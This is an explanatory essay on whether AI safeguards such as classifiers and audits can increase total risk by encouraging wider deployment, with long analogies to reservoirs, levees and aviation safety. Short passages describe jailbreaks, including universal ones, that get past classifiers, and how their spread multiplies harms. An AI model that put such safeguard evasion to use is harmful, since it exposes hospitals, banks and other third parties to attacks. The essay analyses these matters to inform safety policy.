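# Can AI safeguards increase total risk? The reservoir effect as a precedent

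## What it means for a safeguard to increase total risk

In AI safety, a safeguard is any measure that a developer, government or outside body takes to reduce harm from an AI system. Most safeguards make each use of a system safer. Whether they also reduce the system's total harm depends on how many people then use it, and for what.

Suppose a company trains a model that finds software flaws better than nearly any human expert. It decides not to sell the model because criminals could use it to break into hospitals and banks. A year later, the company adds a filter that blocks almost every request of that kind, considers the model safe enough, and starts selling it. Within months, millions of people use it. The filter makes each request far less risky, but there are now millions of requests where there were none before, and a few harmful ones get past the filter. The total harm could be greater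 than if the company had never built the filter.

In 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, similarly kept one model from the public in April and released another of the same class in June behind stronger filters. The worry that a safeguard can increase total risk is older than AI. Hydrologists have argued that a reservoir built against drought can encourage so much growth and dependence on its water that a later drought does more damage.

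### How a release can depend on safeguards

The filter in the invented case is a classifier, a separate AI system that detects dangerous requests or answers and stops the main model from responding. Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some dangerous ones, and a developer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company set its classifiers to block many requests it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Users can also deliberately defeat a classifier with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks are narrow and unlock one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

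An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and developers often run them before release. A tester might give the model a set of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was withholding its new model from general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities.

In an audit, an outside party examines a model or a developer and sometimes issues a certificate. Auditors may repeat the developer's evaluations, attack its classifiers, or check whether the company follows its own rules. Government testing before release is similar. In June 2026 Anthropic promised US government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that they could run their own tests before release.

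A company deciding whether to release a model weighs the revenue it expects, and the good it thinks the model will do, against the possible harm and the lawsuits, regulation and lost reputation that might follow. A classifier changes this balance by reducing the harm. An evaluation or audit by itself changes only what the company, its regulators and its customers believe about the harm. A reassuring result can therefore lead to wider use of the model without making any single use safer, while a worrying one can stop the release.

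### The arithmetic of total risk

Exposure is how much is open to harm. Behind a levee, it is the people and property on the flood plain. For an AI system, it is the number and kind of uses. Vulnerability is how much damage follows when protection fails, for a given exposure. If two hospitals use the same AI system for the same task, they have the same exposure, but the one that has kept staff who can do the task by hand is less vulnerable.

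Risk per use means here the chance that a single use causes harm. Total risk is the expected harm summed over all uses. In the simplest form:

R = N × p × L

R is total risk, N is the number of uses, p is the chance of harm per use, and L is the average damage when harm occurs. Greater exposure mostly raises N, though moving into more sensitive uses can also raise p and L. Greater vulnerability raises L, and so does a more powerful model, which can do more damage when something goes wrong.

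Break-even growth is the factor by which exposure must grow to cancel a given fall in risk per use. If L stays the same, it equals the old p divided by the new p. If L also rises, break-even growth shrinks in proportion, so doubling L halves it.

Suppose a safeguard cuts p from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200,000. Risk per use falls 20-fold, so use must grow 20-fold to cancel the gain. If the safeguard also leads the company to release a model that can do twice the damage per harm, 10-fold growth is enough. The table gives the totals for a system that starts with a million uses a year. One unit is the damage from one harm by the original model.

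| Situation | Uses per year | Chance of harm per use | Damage per harm | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| Safeguard, same use | 1 million | 1 in 200,000 | 1 | 5 |
| Safeguard, use grows 20-fold | 20 million | 1 in 200,000 | 1 | 100 |
| Safeguard, stronger model, use grows 10-fold | 10 million | 1 in 200,000 | 2 | 100 |
| Safeguard, stronger model, use grows 50-fold | 50 million | 1 in 200,000 | 2 | 500 |

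A 20-fold increase in use is large for an established product, but much less so for a model that moves from a few hundred chosen partners to the general public.

The choice of baseline makes a large difference. In the invented case, the company had not released the model, so N started at zero. Any release therefore adds some risk from that model, and there is no break-even factor. The fairer comparison includes the older models that people would otherwise have kept using, each with its own N, p and L. Some use of the new model replaces use of an old one, which lowers total risk if the old one was riskier.

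The formula can also mislead when failures are linked. Twenty million uses at 1 in 200,000 give about 100 harms a year, and if the failures are independent, almost every year will come out near 100. A universal jailbreak links them, because once somebody posts it online, anyone can copy it and use it. Suppose that in one year out of a hundred such a jailbreak spreads and pushes p back up to 1 in 10,000. The long-run average of p rises only to about 1 in 168,000, and break-even growth drops only from 20 to about 17, but the bad year brings 2,000 harms. If the model had stayed at its first million uses with no safeguard, a typical year would have brought 100 harms, and hardly any year would have brought many more.

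L, the damage per harm, is also unlikely to stay constant in such a year. Banks and emergency services can deal with one successful attack far more easily than with hundreds in the same week, so L rises with the number of harms. p may also rise with N, since a model that everyone uses is a more rewarding target for people who look for jailbreaks. If so, anyone who measures p in ordinary months and multiplies will get too low a figure.

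Linkage does help the defender in one way, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can repair a classifier once and protect every user. Anthropic thinks completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make them so slow and costly to find that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that a safeguard can raise total risk rests on a chain of five premises:

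1. The safeguard lowers the risk per use.
2. The people who decide about deployment perceive a fall in risk, correctly or not.
3. Perceived risk was holding deployment back.
4. Deployment therefore grows, through more users, more sensitive uses or more capable models.
5. The growth in exposure, damage or vulnerability outweighs the fall in risk per use.

*Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a possible example of the first four premises. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, makes models more reliable, other things being equal. That reliability may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. The fifth premise would require the extra danger to outweigh the extra reliability, and nobody has shown that it did.

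A safeguard can increase total risk even if nobody makes a mistake. A company that knows precisely how good its classifier is may still find that release has become worth the risk to it, especially if it collects the revenue while other people bear much of the harm. People often attribute risk compensation, the riskier behaviour that follows a safety gain, to overconfidence in the safety measure. Overconfidence can make matters worse, but according to *Notes on risk compensation*, misperception can enlarge the compensating response, shrink it or leave it unchanged.

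With evaluations and audits the first premise may simply be false. If a test changes beliefs and nothing else, there is no fall in risk per use for growth to outweigh, and any additional use of the system adds to total risk. (If the developer repairs the faults that the test uncovered, risk per use does fall, and the ordinary arithmetic applies.)

Much of the disagreement about AI concerns the third premise. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* objected that the effect needs "meaningful restraint", meaning that developers hold back a good deal because they worry about safety, and doubted that they were doing so. If developers release everything as fast as they can whatever the risk, a new safeguard removes no restraint and makes the released systems safer. The essay's author agreed that there was little restraint at the time but thought there was a good chance of more as systems became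 more dangerous. If so, the safeguards most likely to backfire are those that let developers release models they would otherwise have held back.

Even if fear of harm was limiting a model's use, other limits may remain after that fear is gone. The model may be too expensive for most customers, or the company may lack the computers to serve them. Use may then grow threefold or fivefold, well short of the growth needed to offset the safeguard's reduction in risk.

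### Lost gains, higher risk and net harm

Three conclusions are easy to confuse but need separate evidence: that some of the safety gain is lost, that total risk rises, and that society is worse off.

In the worked example, the safeguard would cut total risk from 100 to 5 if use stayed the same. If use of the same model grows fivefold, total risk is 25, so part of the gain is lost but the safeguard has still removed three quarters of the original risk. If use grows thirtyfold, total risk is 150, so the safeguard has increased it. A study that finds people behaving less carefully after a safety improvement therefore supports only the conclusion that part of the gain was lost, unless it also finds that the change in behaviour was large enough to push total risk above its original level.

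Society may still have gained at 150 units of damage. The 29 million additional uses presumably include working software, useful medical advice and many other things people wanted, and one has to weigh these benefits against the 50 extra units of damage. Whether the benefits outweigh the damage depends partly on who bears it. A programmer who uses the model benefits, while a hospital whose records a criminal encrypts with the model's help may never have been a customer. It also depends on the kind of harm. Adding up gains and losses is reasonable enough for stolen credit cards, but much less so for a catastrophe that society can't recover from.

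Society can also lose from a safeguard that lowers total risk. An example would be a classifier that blocks a large share of legitimate medical research to prevent a very small number of minor harms.

### Early aviation

In civil aviation, risk per use and total risk have long moved in different directions. Flying could kill people in large numbers only after aircraft became safe enough for many people to use. *Notes on risk compensation* points out that if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, no one would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

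Between 1945 and 1972, the risk of death per airline passenger fell to about a seventh, but deaths rose more than fivefold because passenger numbers grew 40-fold. The airline trade association IATA (2005) counted 428 deaths in commercial aircraft accidents in 2004 and gave a similar number for 1945, when airlines carried 9 million passengers. Flight Safety Australia's *The year of flying dangerously* puts the 1972 toll, the worst of any year, at 2,373 deaths among about 360 million passengers. These counts come from different datasets, so the ratios are rough.

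Damage per harm also rose. Airliner crashes peaked at 99 in 1948 and had fallen to 72 by 1972, but the 1972 crashes killed many more people because the aircraft were larger.

After 1972, risk per passenger fell faster than traffic grew, so total deaths fell. Airlines carried 3.4 billion passengers in 2015, more than nine times as many as in 1972, and Flight Safety Australia gives 560 deaths for that year. Risk per passenger had fallen about 40-fold. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra similarly found that deaths per passenger boarding were 39 times lower in 2018–2022 than in 1968–1977, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. Ground-proximity warnings, collision-avoidance systems and better crew training contributed to the improvement. According to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Number of Yearly Fatalities due to Air Transport Crashes, 1918-2021*, the yearly death toll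 in the 2010s was about the same as in the 1930s, despite far more traffic.

Safety was only one reason for that growth. Aircraft also became faster, and more people could afford to fly. The totals don't distinguish passengers who flew because it was safer from those who would have flown anyway, so they support the arithmetic of the fifth premise much better than the causal steps before it. *Notes on risk compensation* offers a plausible reason why the later improvements lasted. Once flying was safe enough for wide use, people had little to gain from recklessness beyond perhaps a slightly cheaper ticket and a few minutes saved on the safety video.

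## How reservoirs can make water shortages worse

Socio-hydrology is the study of how people and water systems change one another over time. Its researchers ask, for example, how a new dam affects where people settle, what farmers plant and how a city prepares for the next drought.

Di Baldassarre, Wanders and colleagues (2018), in *Water shortages worsened by reservoir effects*, argued that reservoirs can make droughts more harmful through two mechanisms. In the supply–demand cycle, a larger water supply enables more demand, which uses up the added water. In the reservoir effect, long reliance on a reservoir increases vulnerability, so a severe drought does more damage. The paper is a perspective article by ten drought scientists, who reviewed earlier research and illustrated their argument with global figures and a few cities, but did not set out to test either mechanism.

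Popular accounts sometimes merge the supply–demand cycle with the reservoir effect. Utrecht University's *Building dams and reservoirs leads to more water use and shortage*, a press page about the paper, describes the spiral of supply and demand and calls it the "reservoir effect". The usual summary, that reservoirs drive demand, fits only the cycle. The reservoir effect comes from dependence, which can make a drought more damaging even in a town whose water use never grows. Rising water use after a dam opens is therefore evidence for the cycle, but evidence for the reservoir effect must show that a drought of a given severity does more damage than it would have done without the dam.

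### The supply–demand cycle

The cycle runs as follows:

1. In a drought, people want more water than the system can deliver.
2. The shortage costs farms, businesses and households money.
3. These losses create public pressure on the government to act.
4. The government builds or enlarges a reservoir.
5. Supply rises and the shortage ends.
6. With plenty of water available, more people and farms move in, and existing users consume more.
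7. Demand catches up with supply, and the next drought brings another shortage.

Planners intend steps 1 to 5, in which a shortage leads to storage and the storage removes the shortage. Steps 6 and 7 turn this into a self-reinforcing cycle, with water use rising each time.

The price of water partly explains step 6. Dams are expensive to build but cheap to run. Kallis (2010), in *Coevolution in water resource development*, points out that once a large project is finished, the utility has spare capacity and a strong incentive to charge only the small running cost. Cheap water encourages people to use more, until consumption nears the limit of supply. By then the city has more people and appliances that need water, which strengthens the case for another dam.

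This cycle can happen without anyone feeling safer or behaving carelessly. A farmer who plants more because there is more water is using the reservoir as intended. This makes the cycle an imperfect precedent for AI safeguards. A reservoir supplies the water that growth needs, whereas a filter on an AI system supplies only protection, so use of the system grows only if someone decides that it is now safe enough to use.

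### The reservoir effect

Dependence builds up by a different route:

1. The reservoir carries the region through ordinary droughts, and years pass without a shortage.
2. People have less reason to prepare for one.
3. The long run of plentiful water also leads them to rely on it more heavily.
4. A drought comes that is severe enough to drain the reservoir, and it does more damage because people are both less prepared and more dependent.
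5. The damage creates pressure for more storage, which can deepen the reliance.

Suppose a village stops maintaining its wells after a dam opens nearby, and its farmers replace wheat with fruit trees. The village may use the same amount of water as before, but in a severe drought it has no wells to fall back on, and the farmers can't skip a year's planting with fruit trees as they could with wheat. In the formula R = N × p × L from the previous section, L has risen while N has stayed the same.

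Di Baldassarre and colleagues named the reservoir effect after the levee effect, in which flood protection encourages people to build behind a levee and take fewer precautions. *Water shortage due to storage?*, Di Baldassarre's short account of the paper for general readers, calls the reservoir effect "arguably even more dangerous". A levee makes floods less frequent, which often offsets some of the extra damage when a flood does get through. With a reservoir, the supply–demand cycle can also take away the benefit of less frequent shortages.

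Suppose a levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100, but building behind it triples the damage from each flood from 100 units to 300. Expected damage still falls, from 5 units a year to 3. If a reservoir changes the chance and damage of water shortages by the same amounts, expected damage also falls to 3 at first. But if demand then grows until shortages are as frequent as before, expected damage rises to 15. It returns to 5 even earlier, when the yearly chance of a shortage reaches 1 in 60.

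The physical reason is that users of a reservoir share a supply, so each new user leaves less water for the others, whereas new houses behind a levee don't make the levee lower.

### World trends, Las Vegas and Melbourne

*Water shortage due to storage?*, by Di Baldassarre and colleagues, reports that the world's reservoir storage capacity grew faster than its water demand in the 1960s and 1970s, but that demand has grown faster in more recent decades. Demand has therefore been reducing the margin that earlier dams created. When a drought comes, this can make the shortage more severe or, where people pump groundwater to get through it, deplete the aquifer.

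Storage came first and demand followed, which fits the supply–demand cycle. But much the same pattern would have appeared if population and income had steadily pushed up demand while dam building slowed for unrelated reasons, such as a lack of good sites. World totals also combine countries that built many dams with countries where demand grew for other reasons.

Las Vegas is the paper's main example of the cycle in a single city. When Lake Mead filled behind the Hoover Dam in the 1930s, the city had enough groundwater for its needs. The authorities later built a pipeline system to bring water from the lake. They expected the population to grow from under 100,000 to 400,000 by 2000, but it grew to about 1.5 million. In 2015 the city added another intake at the lake in response to drought.

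Di Baldassarre and colleagues think the new supply partly explains why growth so far exceeded the forecast, but they can't say how much it contributed. A city of 1.5 million in that desert plainly needed the lake, but people may have moved there for jobs, cheap housing or the weather. If so, the lake only removed a limit on growth. That could still be enough to produce the supply–demand cycle if the limit would otherwise have held. The city might instead have found water elsewhere, in which case Lake Mead changed less than the population figures suggest.

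The paper's Melbourne case concerns the Thomson reservoir, the city's largest, and the Millennium Drought, which lasted about a decade and ended in 2010. The reservoir gave the city a large buffer against dry years, but the drought lasted longer than the buffer could comfortably cover. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows what Melbourne would have suffered without the dam. The stored water clearly helped during the drought, so establishing a reservoir effect would require showing that a Melbourne without the reservoir, presumably smaller or more sparing with water, would have lost less. The paper also says that researchers have hardly quantified the feedbacks in either mechanism.

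### Athens

Athens shows how dependence can delay a response. In 1985 the Mornos reservoir overflowed. According to *Water shortage due to storage?*, the city had more water than it needed for the first time since becoming the Greek capital, and politicians were proud and enthusiastic. A 1987 law called water a natural gift and an undeniable right of every citizen. The authorities believed that Mornos could meet existing needs and also supply areas not yet on the network.

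A severe drought began in 1989. Inflows fell that year and again in 1990, but at first the city kept withdrawing as much water as before. The government took conservation measures only when supplies had become critical. The delay increased the danger because every month of normal withdrawals left less water for the rest of the drought.

People seem to have been much more confident than the dam's added supply justified. Sargentis, Ioannidis and colleagues (2019) estimate in *The Development of the Athens Water Supply System* that the system could supply 244 million cubic metres a year before Mornos and 300 million after it, an increase of less than a quarter. An overflowing reservoir is better evidence of recent rain than of how much water the system can deliver through several dry years.

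The Athens case is good evidence of complacency but weaker evidence that the reservoir made the shortage worse. Governments without large reservoirs also respond late to droughts, and without Mornos, Athens would have entered this one with less capacity. Testing whether the reservoir added to the damage would require comparing Athens with a similar city that faced the same drought with less storage.

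Researchers disagree about the growth of water demand in Athens. Kallis traces a supply–demand cycle back to the nineteenth century. Between 1860 and 1879, the restoration of a Roman aqueduct increased the municipal supply sixfold. Wealthy families could then install the washbasins and lavatories they had known abroad, and officials and professionals who could afford the fees copied them. By 1874, demand had reached a record 44 litres per person per day. Shortages returned, and in the summer of 1889 both the public fountains and private supplies ran dry. Kallis offers this as an interpretation of the city's history and says it is not meant to prove the theory.

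Sargentis and colleagues give a more conventional explanation, in which Athens grew for political reasons and engineers had to expand the water supply to keep up. The city had about 12,000 inhabitants in 1834, when it became the capital, and twice as many a decade later, long before any modern dam. Its later growth had much to do with Greeks fleeing Turkey after the Asia Minor disaster of 1922 and people leaving the countryside after the civil war of 1946–1949, none of whom came because of a reservoir.

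The two accounts can both be true. Wars and government jobs can explain how many people lived in Athens, while cheap and convenient water helps explain how much each of them used. Prices support Kallis's mechanism more for the Marathon dam than for Mornos. Sargentis and colleagues attribute most of a steep fall in the price of water between 1910 and 1935 to the Marathon dam and the new distribution network. In the 1970s, however, the price rose because Mornos was costing more than expected.

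Income also affects water demand. In *Estimating urban residential water demand determinants and forecasting water demand*, Bithas and Stoforos linked a drastic increase in the city's projected demand for 2000–2010 to rising incomes. A household that buys a dishwasher because it has become richer would have bought one without a new reservoir, as long as it still had running water.

Events after the drought fit the cycle fairly well. Kallis and Coccossis (2003), in *Managing Water for Athens*, found that the authorities focused on producing and delivering water more efficiently but did not question the continued growth in water use. By 2000 another reservoir, Evinos, had raised the system's capacity to 513 million cubic metres a year.

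### A model of two Australian rivers

Within the limits of its assumptions, a model can show what would have happened without a dam, which history alone can't. *The influence of irrigated agriculture, urbanisation and water scarcity on human-water system* (2025) applies such a model to two neighbouring river catchments in New South Wales. It builds on a model that Mazzoleni and colleagues published in 2021.

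The Lachlan River runs inland through dry farmland. Its main reservoir, Wyangala, dates from 1935, and a higher wall in 1971 raised its capacity from 375 to 1,220 gigalitres (a gigalitre is a billion litres). The researchers ran the model once with the enlargement and once without.

In the model, farmers who suffer water losses become more aware of drought and cut their demand. As their memory of the losses fades, demand rises again. The larger reservoir spared them losses in the dry spells of the 1970s and 1980s, so their awareness stayed low and irrigation expanded faster. Without the enlargement, repeated droughts kept demand from growing further.

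| Model result for the Lachlan | Reservoir enlarged in 1971 | Reservoir left at 375 gigalitres |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of irrigation demand | Early 1990s | 1960s |
| Irrigators' total losses from low water availability | 107 | 110 |
| Irrigators' total losses from unmet demand | 30 | 30 |
| Losses to the wider community from shortages | Smaller | Larger |

The loss figures are an index of losses relative to the size of the industry. If irrigators want 100 units of water and receive 70, the unmet share is 0.3 and the loss for that period is its square, 0.09. An industry twice as large with the same unmet share would also have a loss of 0.09, even though it would be short by twice as much water.

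On this index, more than tripling the reservoir's capacity made almost no difference to irrigators' total losses by the end of the period, but it changed when the losses came. Irrigators suffered losses more often with the smaller reservoir, while the larger one gave them two fairly comfortable decades followed by very high losses in the Millennium Drought. In absolute terms, losses in that drought were much larger with the enlarged reservoir, because there was far more irrigation to lose. The study finds both the supply–demand cycle and the reservoir effect in this catchment.

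There are two reasons for caution. First, the model sets the maximum possible irrigation demand as a share of the reservoir's full volume, so a larger reservoir allows more demand by assumption. The researchers defend this by noting that modelled demand grew much as real demand did between 1987 and 2000, but comparing the two runs does not independently test whether supply creates demand. Second, the industry with the larger absolute losses had also earned more in the good years. The loss index leaves out those earnings, so it does not show whether farmers, or the region, ended up worse off.

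In the model, the larger reservoir reduced shortages for the towns that made up the rest of the community. The same dam could therefore protect one group better while leaving another more vulnerable.

The neighbouring Hawkesbury–Nepean catchment supplies Sydney, a city of about five million people. Warragamba Dam, completed in 1960, provides up to 80% of the city's water. The study finds no supply–demand cycle there. Water use per person rose only slightly in the decade after the dam opened. Total use grew because the population did, which the researchers attribute to migration and the post-war baby boom. Use per person later fell under water restrictions and conservation programmes, and a new desalination plant did not raise it again.

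The contrast suggests that the cycle operates when lack of water is limiting growth. In the Lachlan, lack of water was holding irrigation back, and farmers could make money from every additional gigalitre. In Sydney, water did not limit how many people came, and few households wanted much more of it at the going price. The argument about safeguards likewise depends on the third premise in the previous section, that perceived risk was holding deployment back. If something else limits deployment, removing the risk leads to little growth.

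The researchers find a reservoir effect in Sydney, but on weaker evidence. They point to the city's heavy reliance on one dam, its growing population and its drying climate. They did not run the model without Warragamba, so they can't show that the dam increased the damage from any drought. When they modeled the city's actual policies, the Millennium Drought caused no shortage losses. It caused large losses only when they modeled residents who waited for a shortage before saving water. Reliance on the dam was therefore dangerous mainly when combined with a late response, much as in Athens.

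Dependence can also make a decision hard to reverse. Irrigators in the Murray–Darling Basin, which includes the Lachlan, have become a powerful lobby, and governments have repeatedly lowered their targets for returning water to the environment. Shortages do not always lead to more storage, however. After recent droughts, people in both catchments called for larger reservoirs, but a proposal to add 650 gigalitres of storage to Wyangala failed because its financial return was poor and it would probably have harmed wetlands downstream.

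### Jevons and the rebound effect

The supply–demand cycle resembles an older idea in economics. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal, because people would find more uses for cheaper steam power. Economists now call it a rebound effect when extra use offsets part of the savings from greater efficiency, and backfire when extra use exceeds those savings.

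More supply and better efficiency can both raise water consumption because they make it cheaper to do things with water. A reservoir adds water, while an efficient sprinkler reduces the amount each field needs.

The Murray–Darling Basin has examples of both. The Australian government paid irrigators to install more efficient equipment in return for part of the water they saved. *The influence of irrigated agriculture, urbanisation and water scarcity on human-water system* cites research in which such projects made irrigation more profitable, so farmers irrigated more land and demand for water rose. The paper describes such a rebound as likely in the Lachlan but does not measure its size there.

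The reservoir effect has no real counterpart in Jevons's argument, which concerns how much people consume, not how badly they suffer when supply fails. The efficiency programme nevertheless produced a similar effect, as farmers moved towards profitable perennial crops such as almonds. Cotton growers can plant less in a dry year, but almond trees need water every year. This change makes a region more vulnerable to a long drought, even if its average water use stays the same.

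### Politics and unequal consumption

A more fundamental criticism is that reservoirs do little by themselves. Kellner (2021) argues in *The controversial debate on the role of water reservoirs* that the debate should focus on the rules for using water and how people make them. For example, if a new reservoir provides more water in the dry season, somebody decides whether farmers may use it to irrigate more land. Kellner believes that reservoirs can relieve scarcity where rules ensure fair and sustainable use.

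Politics may also explain why the reservoir exists. Dam building is a lucrative industry with influence over governments. Kellner's *Building new reservoirs can have unexpected consequences on water security* (Advanced Science News, 2021) cites a 2003 study of Athens, which found that social and political choices did more than nature to lower the level of a nearby reservoir. Supporters of new dams then used the story of scarcity to argue for them. Kallis describes a related view among political economists that powerful interests build waterworks to create growth.

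If that is right, a dam and the growth that follows it may share a cause. Politicians and developers who want a bigger city would promote both, and the city might have grown some other way without the dam. A rise in demand after a dam is built is therefore weaker evidence that the dam caused the rise. The reservoir effect still largely holds, because people who have come to depend on a reservoir are vulnerable whatever the reason for building it.

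Other critics ask whose demand is growing. In *Urban water crises driven by elites' unsustainable consumption*, Savelli, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2023) modelled household water use in Cape Town, which nearly ran out of water after a drought between 2015 and 2017. Di Baldassarre is a co-author, so this is partly a revision from within the same research group.

In the model, roughly the richest 14% of households use 51% of the water, much of it for gardens and swimming pools, while the poorest 62% use 27%. An average elite household uses 2,161 litres a day, compared with 41 for a household in an informal settlement.

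The researchers then changed one driver at a time. Higher consumption by the privileged groups strained the city's water more than population growth of 2% a year did, and more than a climate 2°C warmer with 10% less run-off. That ranking depends on how much the researchers changed each driver. They also couldn't directly check the model's figures for each social group, because they had no measurements of actual consumption by group.

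Savelli and colleagues do not reject the supply–demand cycle. They see a risk of a private version, in which wealthy households drill boreholes during a drought, keep using them afterwards and eventually deplete the groundwater. But they object to treating a city as a single user with a single level of vulnerability. In the model, drought restrictions cut an elite household's use from 2,542 litres a day to 1,604, mostly by stopping uses such as watering the garden and filling the pool. A lower-income household's use fell from 197 litres a day to 101, which may not be enough for washing, cooking and laundry. After the drought, wealthy households had their own boreholes, while poorer ones faced permanently higher water tariffs.

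## Evidence from levees and road safety

Researchers have studied the levee effect for longer than the reservoir effect and have measured more of it. Road safety research adds evidence about how individual drivers and cyclists behave when something makes them safer. Both help show how much of a safety gain usually remains after people respond to it.

### From Gilbert White to Hurricane Katrina

The American geographer Gilbert White was questioning levees and dams before he finished his 1942 dissertation, *Human Adjustment to Floods*. Reuss (1993), in *Water Resources People and Issues*, summarizes White's argument that flood works sometimes fail to perform as planned and can increase damage when people risk lives and money on land they believe is safe. ASFPM's *Gilbert F. White, PhD*, a profile from the US association of floodplain managers, quotes his best-known line: "Floods are acts of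 God, but flood losses are largely acts of man."

In the late 1950s White led a six-man team at the University of Chicago that used aerial photographs and building counts to study construction on American flood plains. The United States had spent $4 billion on flood protection in the 21 years since 1936. According to Resources' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*, the team found that average yearly flood losses had kept rising, and that the rise had not slowed much since 1936. Yearly losses are the right measure of total risk, but the finding doesn't show that protection caused the rise. The country was also becoming richer and more populous, and losses might have risen faster without the levees.

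Burby (2006) introduced the phrase "safe development paradox" in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, arguing that the federal government had substantially increased the potential for catastrophic damage by trying to make hazardous areas safer. Katrina struck in August 2005, killing more than 1,800 people and causing over $200 billion in damage.

Burby, Nelson and Sanchez, in *The Problems of Containment and the Promise of Planning*, describe how New Orleans became so exposed to flooding. By about 1900 the city had filled the higher ground along the Mississippi, and new pumps then let it drain the swamps behind. By the 1950s little of that land was left to build on, so the city looked to the swamps further east. Hurricane Betsy flooded most of this area in 1965, when few people lived there. The same year Congress told the Army Corps of Engineers to build levees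 around it. A new interstate highway made the area easy to reach, and a federal flood insurance programme followed in 1968.

The government planned for growth behind these levees. Protecting existing buildings accounted for only 21% of the benefits it used to justify the project. The other 79% were to come from new development that the levees would make possible. The planners therefore counted development that would be exposed to flooding as a benefit, and it probably was one in ordinary years, since people wanted the houses.

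Burby also described a "local government paradox", in which local governments pay little attention to hazards although their citizens suffer most in a disaster. *New Orleans, Louisiana, and Resilience after Katrina* (Beatley, 2009) repeats Burby's observation that the last city plan before Katrina did not mention the flood hazard.

Miami, like New Orleans, lies among low wetlands and had a history of draining them. It also had more hurricanes over the previous 135 years (50 against 36). After 1965, Florida passed laws to protect wetlands and strengthen local planning, and in 1975 Dade County set a boundary for urban growth. Pressure to build on wetlands was strong in both places, but only New Orleans continued to accommodate it.

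### More building and less precaution

The levee effect works in two ways: people build more behind the levee, and they take fewer precautions against floods. Either can happen without the other. If nobody moves in but residents stop flood-proofing their homes, a flood does more damage to the same number of houses.

In the United States, rules cause some of the loss of precaution behind levees that people often attribute to a false sense of security. *Unnatural Disaster*, an article on the Mississippi floods, cites Larry Buss, who chaired an Army Corps committee on flood-proofing. He explained that once a levee meets the requirements of the national flood insurance programme, floodplain management behind it stops, and developers can build as if the flood plain no longer existed. A homeowner who drops an insurance policy because the law no longer requires it may not have thought about the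 levee's strength at all.

Yuba County in northern California shows both channels. *The levee effect revisited* (Hutton, Tobin and Montz, 2019) traces its development from 1980 to 2015 using census data, land-cover records, flood-zone maps and county plans. Local authorities extended and strengthened the levees between 2004 and 2011. The town of Olivehurst grew quickly and its houses rose in value, despite a history of floods. Hutton, Tobin and Montz attribute the expansion to population pressure, the recertification of the levees and the end of compulsory flood insurance. They measured exposure but did not estimate whether yearly flood damage rose or fell.

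Some of the building came before the better levees. Montz and Tobin (2008), in *Livin' Large With Levees*, reported that the county had already permitted several new residential areas on flood-prone land because it expected certification. This makes cause and effect harder to separate. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used the same situation as an example in 1977, in which people build on a flood plain because they expect the government to protect them once they are there, and the government then does so because they are there.

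### What flood studies have measured

Flood researchers measure three things: exposure, the damage from a single flood of a given size, and expected annual damage, which adds up the losses from all possible floods, each weighted by its yearly probability. Only expected annual damage corresponds to total risk, but most studies of the levee effect measure exposure.

*Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares urban growth on leveed flood plains with growth in the surrounding counties, before and after construction. It uses records of thousands of American levee systems and about 70 years of annual land-use data. The county serves as a rough control, because a booming economy should speed up building in both places. Growth accelerated more behind the levees than in the surrounding counties, especially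 in the central and western United States. But in some counties, urban growth slowed after the levee was built. The acceleration also seems to have reversed over time, perhaps because of stricter regulation. The researchers acknowledge that they measured urban expansion and not the risk that came with it.

Levees may raise house prices without raising population. *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments* (Ouazad and Kahn, 2025) studies the levees built after the 1936 Flood Control Act, which eventually protected about 5% of US land. It compares neighbourhoods just inside and just outside the leveed areas over several decades from 1940. House prices rose inside relative to outside, but whether population density rose or fell depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. When land is scarce or hard to build on, buyers may bid up the price of protected houses without many new ones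 being built. Even if density falls, more property may be at risk, since the houses may be larger or more expensive. The paper's simulations show a clearer levee effect than its historical comparison, with people still moving in decades after a single round of construction.

Flood maps inform people about danger but don't hold back water. In the United States, strict building rules and compulsory insurance generally stop at the edge of the official 100-year flood plain, the area with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* (Sanchez, Lawrimore and colleagues, 2024) measured development in 2,330 counties, in 250-metre bands starting at this boundary. The band just outside the boundary held 24% of all developed land in 2019. About 15% of that band was developed, compared with 6% of the land inside the boundary and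 4% of the land more than two kilometres away.

The study interprets this as a safe development paradox, in which people treat land just outside the boundary as safe when it isn't. In Beaufort County, North Carolina, 23% of the buildings that flooded during Hurricane Florence in 2018 stood within 250 metres outside the boundary. But the pattern could have arisen without any map, because towns have always grown near rivers and coasts. If the boundary were attracting development, one would expect faster growth beside it, but between 2001 and 2019 developed land grew by 17–20% in every band outside the flood plain, whatever its distance from the boundary. Growth inside the boundary was slower, at 13%, which suggests that the rules may have discouraged some building on the most dangerous land. The study measures exposure but gives little evidence that the maps increased it.

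Haer, Husby and colleagues (2020), in *The safe development paradox*, estimated all three quantities, though in a simulation of flood protection across the European Union up to 2050. Each regional government raises its dikes when the damage avoided is worth more than the cost. Governments make this calculation only after a flood in one version of the model, and every six years in the other. Households decide whether to flood-proof existing homes, which prevents 85% of the damage, and whether to raise new ones by a metre. They overestimate the danger just after a flood and underestimate it when several years pass without one. Population growth also responds to new dikes, at rates based on Dutch municipalities between 1960 and 2000.

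| Model result for the EU in 2050 | Dikes reviewed only after a flood | Dikes reviewed every six years |
|---|---|---|
| People living in flood-prone areas | About 67 million | About 76 million |
| Average share of residential area that is flood-proofed or raised | 39% | 36% |
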